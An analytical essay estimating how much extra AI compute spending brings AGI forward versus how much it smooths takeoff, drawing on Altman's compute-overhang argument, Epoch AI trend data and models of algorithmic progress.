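# Estimating the timeline cost and the smoothing benefit of scaling AI now

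## The claim that scaling early buys a smoother takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The companies trying to build it rely heavily on scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power, or compute, measured in arithmetic operations called floating-point operations (FLOP). How quickly to spend money on compute is partly a safety question. Faster spending probably brings AGI closer and leaves the world less time to prepare, but some people in the field think it also makes progress smoother. They argue that if developers already use most of the compute they could get, nobody can suddenly add a large amount later, so AI should improve more gradually during the years when mistakes matter most.

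The best-known version of this claim is in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman considers four combinations, in which AGI comes soon or late and the takeoff, meaning the stretch from the first AGI to more powerful successors, is slow or fast. He writes that many people at OpenAI think the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. Short timelines seem easier to coordinate around, he argues, and are more likely to lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff gives people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. But Altman also suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

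This remark is about which kind of future is safer. Anyone who uses it to defend a spending plan also needs to show that the spending moves the world from one kind of future to another. Timelines can be short simply because AGI turns out to be easy. Ten years of steady work and a ten-year halt followed by a sprint are both ten-year timelines, but the sprint would start with ten years' worth of better and cheaper chips. The length of the timeline is therefore a poor guide on its own. Anyone defending the plan needs to estimate how the decision to spend more on compute now would change the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff.

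### What extra money buys

The usual bookkeeping comes from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, who breaks the growth of the largest training run into three inputs:

effective compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much more a developer gets out of each FLOP than in a reference year, thanks to better methods. If 2025 methods need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 is worth ten in 2020.

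Suppose a training run costs $100 million when a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. The run uses 10^26 FLOP, and its effective compute is also 10^26 if that year is the reference year. Some years later, the developer spends $400 million, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, and better algorithms get five times as much out of each FLOP. Physical compute is now 6 × 10^26 FLOP and effective compute is 3 × 10^27, 30 times that of the first run. Only a factor of 4 came from the larger budget, and a developer who kept the budget flat would still have gained the remaining factor of 7.5.

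Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add, so we can count growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten and a doubling is about 0.3 OOM. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses three yearly figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends: training compute grows 5× a year, hardware efficiency 1.37× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Multiplying all three would count hardware twice, since the growth in training compute already includes the effect of better chips. If hardware efficiency means FLOP per dollar, spending grows by 5 divided by 1.37, or about 3.6× a year.

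| Input | Growth in a year | OOM in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the run | about 3.65× | 0.56 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.37× | 0.14 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 15× | 1.18 |

On these figures, money accounts for a little under half of the growth, and algorithms for most of the rest. The algorithmic figure is by far the least certain. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress directly by comparing the compute behind pairs of equally capable models. It finds reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of around 10× a year, but has so little data that it describes the method as quite unreliable. Effective compute would grow by 1.0 OOM a year if algorithms improved at 2× a year, and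 by 1.7 OOM if they improved at 10×. The faster this background growth, the less calendar time any fixed addition of compute can save.

The formula also treats its inputs as more separate than they are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts total efficiency gains at about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, over a period for which an earlier estimate was 22,000×. About 88% of the smaller total (on a logarithmic scale) comes from changes that help more in larger training runs, chiefly the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, which language models now use. A developer who stayed at a small scale would have benefited much less. If that is right, extra spending on compute also brings some extra algorithmic efficiency, and a calculation that changes the budget while holding the algorithms fixed will understate how much sooner AGI arrives.

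A better algorithm makes every installed chip more useful at once, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips made afterward. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this difference in its equations. The more chips are already installed, the larger the sudden jump a single algorithmic discovery can cause.

### Two readings of hardware overhang

That is roughly the worry behind the word "overhang", although people use it for several things. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives what is probably the standard definition, a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Many systems can then run as soon as the first one exists. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI systems stay rare for a time. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* instead emphasizes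 new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. In March 2023, a month after Altman's essay, the confusion prompted a short post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, which reports that researchers share no definition and recommends that they avoid the term or define it each time.

A commenter on that post, trying to work out what Altman could have meant, distinguished an overhang before AGI from one after it. Both ideas are coherent, but short timelines affect the two overhangs in opposite ways.

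Before AGI, the overhang is the compute that developers could quickly buy or redirect but do not yet use for their strongest models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar definition and notes that orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute are a natural unit for it. If the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP and a determined developer could mount one of 10^29 within a year, the overhang is 2 OOM. Very short timelines make the overhang large almost by definition, because AGI would arrive while budgets could still grow substantially, and a developer who saw it coming could quickly raise spending a hundredfold.

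After AGI, the overhang is the room that AI systems have to find more efficient designs for themselves. The first AGI will almost certainly be clumsily designed, and once it can do research, it may discover how to get far more intelligence out of the same compute. The commenter thought it fairly obvious that short timelines make this overhang smaller. An AGI built early, when compute is scarce, must already use it fairly efficiently, while one built late with enormous amounts of compute can be wasteful.

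Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose that the most economical AGI anyone could realistically discover would need 10^25 FLOP to train.

| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that trains the first AGI | 10^27 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Largest run a developer could quickly mount | 10^29 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Overhang before AGI (unused compute) | 2 OOM | 0 OOM |
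| Overhang after AGI (better designs) | 2 OOM | 5 OOM |
| Total room for rapid growth | 4 OOM | 5 OOM |

When unused compute and better designs are counted together, the early and late totals differ by just 1 OOM, although unused compute alone would suggest that Altman has it backwards and better designs alone would suggest that he is plainly right. The difference comes entirely from the largest run a developer could quickly mount, which is 10^29 FLOP in the early case and 10^30 in the late one because the world has more and cheaper chips later on. The most robust version of Altman's point is therefore that an early AGI has less hardware to expand into, however the expansion divides between buying chips and improving designs. Even with equal totals, the speed of expansion may differ, because buying and installing chips takes at least months, while a better algorithm can run on the installed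 ones immediately.

The example also assumes that the early AGI is the economical one, which may not be true if it came early because of heavy spending. Developers can reach the AGI threshold with cruder algorithms by using more compute. This uses up spare hardware but leaves more efficiency improvements undiscovered, creating a software overhang.

The amount of unused compute depends a good deal on the date. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips without much trouble. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and demand has overtaken supply to the point where rents for four-year-old chips are rising. Several leading developers told Albergotti,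 for *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026), that they now worry they spent too little on compute. So Altman wrote when there was a lot of unused compute, and much of it is now in use. But most chips at any moment are not working on the largest training run, so a company could still make a sudden jump by moving its chips from serving customers to training. Davidson identifies a rapid rise in the share of chips devoted to the largest run as one of the main ways takeoff could be very fast.

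### Timeline cost and smoothing benefit

Comparing the two effects requires a definition of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a stated partial level of automation to a stated full or superhuman level. An estimate of its length means little without both end points. Altman's takeoff begins with AGI, as does the one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's ends at AGI. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them, where "readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year. Extra compute might easily lengthen Davidson's takeoff without lengthening Altman's.

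The timeline cost of extra compute spending is how much earlier it makes a specified milestone arrive. If the spending moves AGI from June 2032 to January 2032, the timeline cost is five months. The smoothing benefit is how much the same spending lengthens takeoff or lowers its peak growth rate. The peak growth rate is the fastest rate at which capability rises during takeoff, usually measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute per year. Two takeoffs of the same length can have different peaks. Suppose AI has to cross 4 OOM and takes four years. It could cross 1 OOM every year, or half an OOM in each of the first three years and 2.5 OOM in the last. The second takeoff has a peak two and a half times as high, and most people who worry about fast takeoffs would much prefer the first.

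"Cost" and "benefit" are convenient labels. Using them assumes that more time before AGI and a gentler takeoff are both good, without assuming how good each is.

Altman's argument gives the direction of each effect but not its size. The reasoning about overhang is equally compatible with losing five months to gain an extra year of takeoff and with losing two years to gain an extra month, which are very different trade-offs. The sizes are hard to estimate both because data is missing and because one of the main unknowns pushes the two effects in opposite directions. AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a leading developer stops scaling up its training runs for a while and then resumes. In one, capability quickly returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, growth resumes at the old rate and the developer never makes up the lost time.

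Real cases will fall between these. Suppose developers hold back for t years, and let c be the share of the missed progress that they recover at once when they stop holding back. AGI then comes (1 − c) × t years later than it would have, and c × t years' worth of progress arrives all at once. With a two-year restraint and c at 0.25, AGI comes eighteen months later and six months of progress arrives at once. With c at 0.75, AGI comes six months later and eighteen months of progress arrives at once. Scaling early gives up the delay and avoids the sudden progress, so it looks more useful the higher c is. If c is low, it looks nearly pointless, because it gives up a long delay to avoid a small jump.

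AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in the middle without claiming to know where, but most of its considerations favour a lower c. Developers learn from each run how to do the next one, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investors and researchers, which a developer forgoes while it holds back. The rush to catch up does harm only in some cases. If the restraint lifts gradually, the recovered progress spreads out. If it ends well before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, developers finish catching up before Davidson's takeoff starts, and scaling early would have meant (1 − c) × t fewer years of preparation without smoothing that takeoff.

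## Choosing the extra compute, the baseline and the measures

"Spend more on compute now" is too vague a proposal to quantify. We first need to know when the extra compute appears, what developers would have done without it, and which outcome we care about. The amount of money isn't enough to specify the timing, because equal amounts of extra spending can add compute at different times, just as a two-year restraint that ends before takeoff can involve the same sum as one that ends in the middle of it.

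### Four ways to add compute

A developer can give one training run a larger share of the chips it already has, buy one extra batch of chips, raise its spending permanently by some factor, or make its spending grow faster. Suppose its baseline spending on chips is $10 billion in year 1 and doubles every year, as it did for many years before. Each year's largest run uses a fixed share of all the chips bought so far. Suppose also that chips last forever and never get cheaper, which is false but keeps the arithmetic simple.

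| What changes | Chip spending in years 1 to 4 ($ billion) | Largest run in years 1 to 4, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The year 1 run uses twice the usual share of chips | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| One extra purchase of $10 billion | 20, 20, 40, 80 | 1.5, 1.25, 1.13, 1.06 |
| Spending doubles permanently | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 |
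| Spending triples every year instead of doubling | 10, 30, 90, 270 | 1, 1.25, 1.75, 2.56 |

The single larger run does not increase chip spending, and a year later the developer is back on its old path. The run makes AGI arrive earlier only if it produces AGI itself or if the developer carries something over from it, such as experience or revenue.

An extra purchase has a longer-lasting effect, but the effect shrinks as the total stock of chips grows. In practice it would shrink faster than the table shows, because later spending buys more compute per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026, last updated 5 November) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar spent in year 4 buys more than three times as much compute as a dollar spent in year 1.

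Permanently doubling spending gradually doubles the size of the largest run, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Faster growth has no effect in year 1 but has the largest effect by year 4. By then it has cost an extra $250 billion, compared with $150 billion for the permanent doubling. The gap keeps widening after that, so assuming a decade of faster growth can produce almost any estimate of the timeline cost.

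It can be hard to tell whether announced spending is extra compute or part of the baseline. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But OpenAI's computing power had already quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so much of the $50 billion may be needed just to keep growing at that rate.

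Developers seem to have a lot of room for a larger run on existing chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final runs behind their released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, so if final runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used around 5% of the total.

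A developer willing to stop most of its experiments and turn away many of its customers could therefore attempt a run several times larger without buying anything. It would lose revenue and discover fewer algorithms. The physical capacity exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could do more than twenty runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

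Run size and spending can also move in opposite directions, so the size of a company's newest model can be a misleading measure of its spending. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier whole-numbered generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Data centre construction continued, and Epoch AI pointed out that this left more compute available relative to the size of training runs, so run size could soon start growing again.

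The four options also differ in how soon they take effect. Moving chips between uses might take weeks or months, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a decision in late 2026 to build one adds most of its compute from late 2028. Outside suppliers can also deliver budgeted capacity late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion in October 2026 for this reason. An estimate should therefore date the extra compute from when the chips start working.

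### What would have happened anyway

The baseline is harder to choose, because nobody will ever observe it. Forecasts of spending in 2027 already differ by more than most proposals would add. Fortune (2026) gives an average analyst forecast for capital investment by Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta of about $724 billion in 2026 and nearly $950 billion in 2027. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), though its group of companies may be wider. An extra $200 billion in 2027 would add about a fifth to the lower forecast, but the higher forecast may already include that spending.

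The amount of extra compute also depends on whether rivals would have bought the same chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about as much computing power as 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but the deal added no chips to the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. When supply is that tight, a developer that spends $20 billion more may outbid rivals for $15 billion worth of chips and lead manufacturers to make only $5 billion worth of new ones.

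Displacing a rival can still have an effect. If the chips move from a company with mediocre models to one with the best, the largest training run can grow while the world total stays the same. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's compute will grow by 3.4× a year through 2027, with 2.25× coming from growth in the world's stock of AI chips and 1.5× from the company's rising share of that stock. A baseline needs a separate figure for each, because the company's share has to stop growing when there are no more chips to take from others.

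Some of the extra spending may also just be planned spending that happens earlier. A developer that buys chips in 2027 instead of 2028 has more compute for a year, then returns to its original path. If no important milestone falls within that year, the early purchase doesn't directly change when any milestone arrives.

### Saturation

The two paths can also meet because both reach a ceiling. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

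We use that as the baseline, starting in 2026, and assume that the two developers can never obtain more than 80% of the world's compute. If they spend faster, so that their share grows by 60% a year instead of 33%, they reach that ceiling in 2029 rather than 2031. In 2029 they have 80% on the fast path and 47% on the baseline, a difference of about 0.2 OOM. From 2031 onwards there is no difference, because both paths are at the ceiling.

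If AI first becomes able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2033, the early spending has changed neither the start of takeoff nor its speed, so the timeline cost and the smoothing benefit are both zero. If AI reaches that level in 2029, the extra compute may be the reason, and both effects can be greater than zero.

The result is exactly zero only if everything else is the same on both paths. Early orders might persuade chipmakers to build more factories, which would raise the ceiling, and several years with better models might change how fast researchers find new algorithms. People also get to study stronger models between 2027 and 2031, a benefit that the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff don't measure.

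Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. The world probably had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million in operation, so the five companies together used between 38% and 51% of the total and still had room to grow before reaching the ceiling on chips.

They may run out of money first. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers are using all the spare chips, growing their compute by 4× a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would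 be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

So how much saturation matters depends a good deal on one's timelines. Someone who expects takeoff to begin in 2028 can mostly ignore it, but someone who expects it in the 2040s should probably assume that spending will have levelled off by then on either path, in which case scaling early does little to smooth or hasten takeoff.

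### Four measures of the outcome

The simplest outcome to report is the date of a named milestone, but a lot depends on the name. Suppose extra compute brings 20% automation forward by eighteen months and 100% automation forward by six. The timeline cost is then either eighteen months or six, and the takeoff between the two milestones gets longer by the difference:

change in duration = months by which the start moves earlier − months by which the end moves earlier

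Here takeoff lasts a year longer, entirely because it starts sooner. AGI arrives six months earlier, but fairly capable AI is available to study and use for a larger share of the time that remains. This may or may not be a good trade, but the phrase "a year more of takeoff" can easily make it sound as if there is an extra year before AGI.

The estimated duration also depends on which tasks are counted. In 2023 Davidson gave about a 50% chance that, assuming AGI by 2100, AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy to 100% in less than three years. When he counted only tasks in AI research and development, the probability fell to about 30%. He expected AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development. Both estimates cover the time AI takes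 to become able to do the tasks, and deployment could take longer. Davidson weakly expected that, if AGI is aligned, going from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks in deployment would take about ten years.

Peak growth rate is worth measuring as well as duration because growth need not be steady, so a takeoff can become longer and still have a higher peak growth rate. Davidson's best guess was that 100% automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, a ratio known as the FLOP gap. He expected effective compute to grow by more than 5× a year between the two milestones, and possibly by 100×. At a steady rate, crossing the gap would take nearly six years at 5× a year and two years at 100×.

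The invented case below uses the 4 OOM gap and the same shifts of eighteen and six months.

| | Baseline | With extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | January 2031 | July 2029 |
| AI can automate 100% of cognitive tasks | January 2034 | July 2033 |
| Duration of takeoff | 3 years | 4 years |
| Growth in each year of takeoff (OOM) | 1.2, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 2.2 |
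| Peak growth rate (OOM a year) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time spent in the first OOM | 10 months | 24 months |
| Time spent in the third OOM | 8.6 months | 5.5 months |

This could happen if extra chips pushed AI past the 20% threshold while its algorithms were still crude. Progress would be slow for a few years, until AI researchers became good enough to find the missing algorithms quickly. The extra compute makes takeoff a year longer, which counts as smoothing if we measure duration. But the peak growth rate is much worse, since effective compute grows about 160-fold in the final year, compared with 25-fold in the fastest year of the baseline.

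The last two rows give the time spent within a capability band, which is probably the measure closest to what people want from a slow takeoff. For example, someone might care mainly about the period when AI can do useful safety research but cannot yet escape human control. The extra compute more than doubles that period if it is the first OOM of takeoff, but shortens it by about three months if it is the third. The drawback is that users must decide in advance which capabilities matter, and people who disagree about the danger will choose different bands.

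The peak also depends on the averaging period, which is a smaller technical problem. If 1 OOM of the final year's growth came in a single quarter, the growth rate for that quarter would be 4 OOM per year. Two estimates of peak growth are comparable only when they use the same period.

Milestones based on automation are also hard to observe, because people can't tell from the number of current users what AI could "readily" automate. Benchmarks give dates that people can check. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a band 14 points wide would last about a year at the current pace. But nobody knows which score corresponds to 20% automation.

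### Current figures

These are the most useful inputs available in early November 2026.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× a year | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× a year | current trend | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | over $210 billion, up 84% in a year | third quarter of 2026 | Fitzgerald |
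| The same companies' forecasts of their capital spending | $720–740 billion | all of 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run | no public measurement | – | – |

The capital spending figure is the most reliable of these because it comes from company accounts. It is also a reasonable guide to the world's supply of chips, since these four companies and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But it is not a good measure of the largest training run, as OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost only about $500 million in total.

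Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4× to 6× a year (90% confidence interval), but warns that it has little data on closed models since early 2025. The trend may slow even if nobody decides to slow it. Developers have been making their training runs about 1.4× longer each year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach the longest sensible length, about nine months, around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×. Over four years, the two rates produce runs that differ nearly fourfold in compute, so a baseline that extends the old trend could be wrong by more than the effect under study.

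Nobody outside the companies has measured what share of chips the largest run uses, and both the total number of chips and the size of the run are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total from revenues, prices and media reports, mostly to within a factor of about 1.5, and includes chips that may not be installed yet. The companies keep the size of their newest runs mostly secret.

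The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The world's chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 16 million H100s, could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in three months at 40% of their peak speed. Grok 4's training would have used about 1% of that. The true share could easily be several times higher, because xAI trained Grok 4 earlier, when there were fewer chips, and somebody may well have done a larger run since. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that a company could gather at most 10% to 40% of existing chips for one run spread across several sites, which would still allow much larger runs.

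That room may not shrink by itself. The computing power used by the largest training run has grown about 3.6× a year, not counting the effect of longer runs, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If both rates held, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips would rise by only about a fifth each year. The leading developers could own or rent most of those chips well before any single run used more than a small part of them.

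## How far extra compute brings advanced AI forward

Once we know how much extra compute a developer will have, we can estimate the timeline cost by hand:

months gained = 12 × extra compute in OOM ÷ yearly growth of effective compute in OOM

Reaching a milestone such as AGI takes an unknown amount of effective compute, but the rule works without that number. A developer who is 0.3 OOM ahead of the baseline reaches the milestone when the baseline is still 0.3 OOM short, so the extra compute saves the time the baseline would have taken to cover the last 0.3 OOM.

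If training compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 12-fold, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOM), each year. Doubling the compute adds 0.30 OOM, which brings advanced AI forward by about 3.3 months. If compute instead grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 60× (the highest published headline estimate), effective compute grows 300-fold, or 2.48 OOM, each year, and the same doubling brings advanced AI forward by only about 1.5 months.

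Extra compute brings a milestone forward only if the developer is still ahead of the baseline when the milestone arrives. In the earlier example, one additional $10 billion purchase made the largest run 1.5 times as big in year 1 but only 1.06 times as big in year 4. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that purchase brings a year 1 milestone forward by two months and a year 4 milestone forward by nine days.

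The rule uses the baseline's growth rate just before the milestone, which may be very different from today's. If the supply of chips has stopped growing by then and only algorithms are improving, at 3× a year, a doubling saves about 7.6 months. If AI systems are doing much of the research by then, effective compute may grow so quickly that a doubling saves only a few weeks. The timeline cost of a given lead is therefore smallest in very fast takeoffs.

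### How fast algorithms improve

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of the compute developers needed for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by about 3× to 4× a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the falling price of using models rather than the cost of training them.

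More recent estimates are mostly higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses families of models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. It attributes any further improvement in the best models over time to better algorithms, then uses the same relationship to convert that improvement into an equivalent increase in compute. The central result is 6× a year, but it depends heavily on which family is used. Using only Meta's LLaMA 2 models gives 4×, while using only its LLaMA 3.1 models gives 20×.

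The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The analysis tracks, over time, the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. Some of the resulting rates are barely believable, with one score giving 2× a year and another about 30,000×. A weighted average gives roughly 60×, the median is 16×, and the author's overall estimate is 20×.

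In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high average on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with enormous compute. The author removed both and still got an average of 44×, with the median unchanged, and the critic withdrew the claim.

A more serious problem is that the analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, and they know that the goal is achievable. The hand rule requires the rate at which better algorithms advance the frontier, which could be much slower. Multiplying the growth of the largest training runs by a catch-up rate therefore probably overstates the growth of effective compute at the frontier, so the 1.5-month figure is probably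 too low.

| Source | Improvement in algorithms per year | Uncertainty range | Months saved by a doubling, if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 3.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 1–50× | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.1 |
| MIRI, author's overall view | 20× | 2–200× | 1.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | – | 1.5 |

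The best guess of 10× comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews this literature and concludes that the evidence looks "pretty shoddy". But the hand rule is fairly insensitive to this guess because it uses the logarithm of the growth rate. The table's estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 20, while the months saved differ by only a factor of two.

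### When more compute also improves the algorithms

The calculations so far assume that algorithms improve at the same speed however much compute the developer has. That may be badly wrong. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress at 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Better training data could explain much of that gain. Another possible explanation is that some improvements help more in larger runs. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The runs were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude.

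In the extreme case, all algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. A developer with twice the baseline's compute would then have the algorithms the baseline will have once its own compute doubles. Compute growing 5× a year doubles every 5.2 months, so the extra compute would bring advanced AI forward by 5.2 months, instead of the 3.1 months that the hand rule gives for algorithmic progress of 3× a year.

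*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a similar relationship from a different mechanism, in which developers use compute for experiments that lead to better algorithms. The paper measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, developed this measure and found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

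The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how quickly algorithms improve when a developer uses an amount E of compute for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which varies with E^λ ÷ A^β. As algorithms get better, the same amount of experimental compute brings smaller percentage gains, because good ideas become harder to find. Steady progress therefore requires E^λ to grow as fast as A^β. In OOM a year, algorithms eventually improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. For example, if λ/β were 1 and experimental compute grew by 0.7 OOM a year, algorithms would also improve by 0.7 OOM a year.

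Whitfill and his coauthors then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of all the compute used for research and development (R&D). Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and so:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which this model allows only if ε was also constant. If ε stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of R&D compute would then lengthen a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months.

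The same equations imply that permanently doubling R&D compute brings every later milestone forward by one compute doubling time, or 5.2 months if R&D compute grows 5× a year. The full gain takes a while to appear because part of it comes from algorithms the developer has yet to discover. Whitfill and his coauthors estimate that algorithmic progress takes some months to get halfway to its new path. Doubling compute for only a year would bring milestones forward by somewhat less.

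This matters more for large changes in spending. Suppose compute has been growing 5× a year and algorithms have been improving 3× a year, and then compute growth slows to about 2.2× a year, which is half as many orders of magnitude per year. Suppose also that a milestone was due two years after the slowdown began.

| | Algorithms still improve 3× a year | Algorithmic progress slows in proportion |
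|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives after | 2.8 years | 4 years |
| Delay from the slowdown | 10 months | 24 months |

Spending enough to prevent the slowdown would bring advanced AI forward by ten months in the first case and two years in the second. Both cases use the same amount of extra compute, so whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters more here than the choice between 3× and 10× a year.

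### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that within a family of AI models with the same algorithms, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and his coauthors tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They mostly inferred the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

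They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. This slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently in the biggest one. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and the R² rose to 0.949.

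The slope, ε in the equation above, is about 0.45, so with the same algorithms, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Combined with METR's trend and the growth of training compute, this slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.5× a year (95% confidence interval roughly 2× to 37×).

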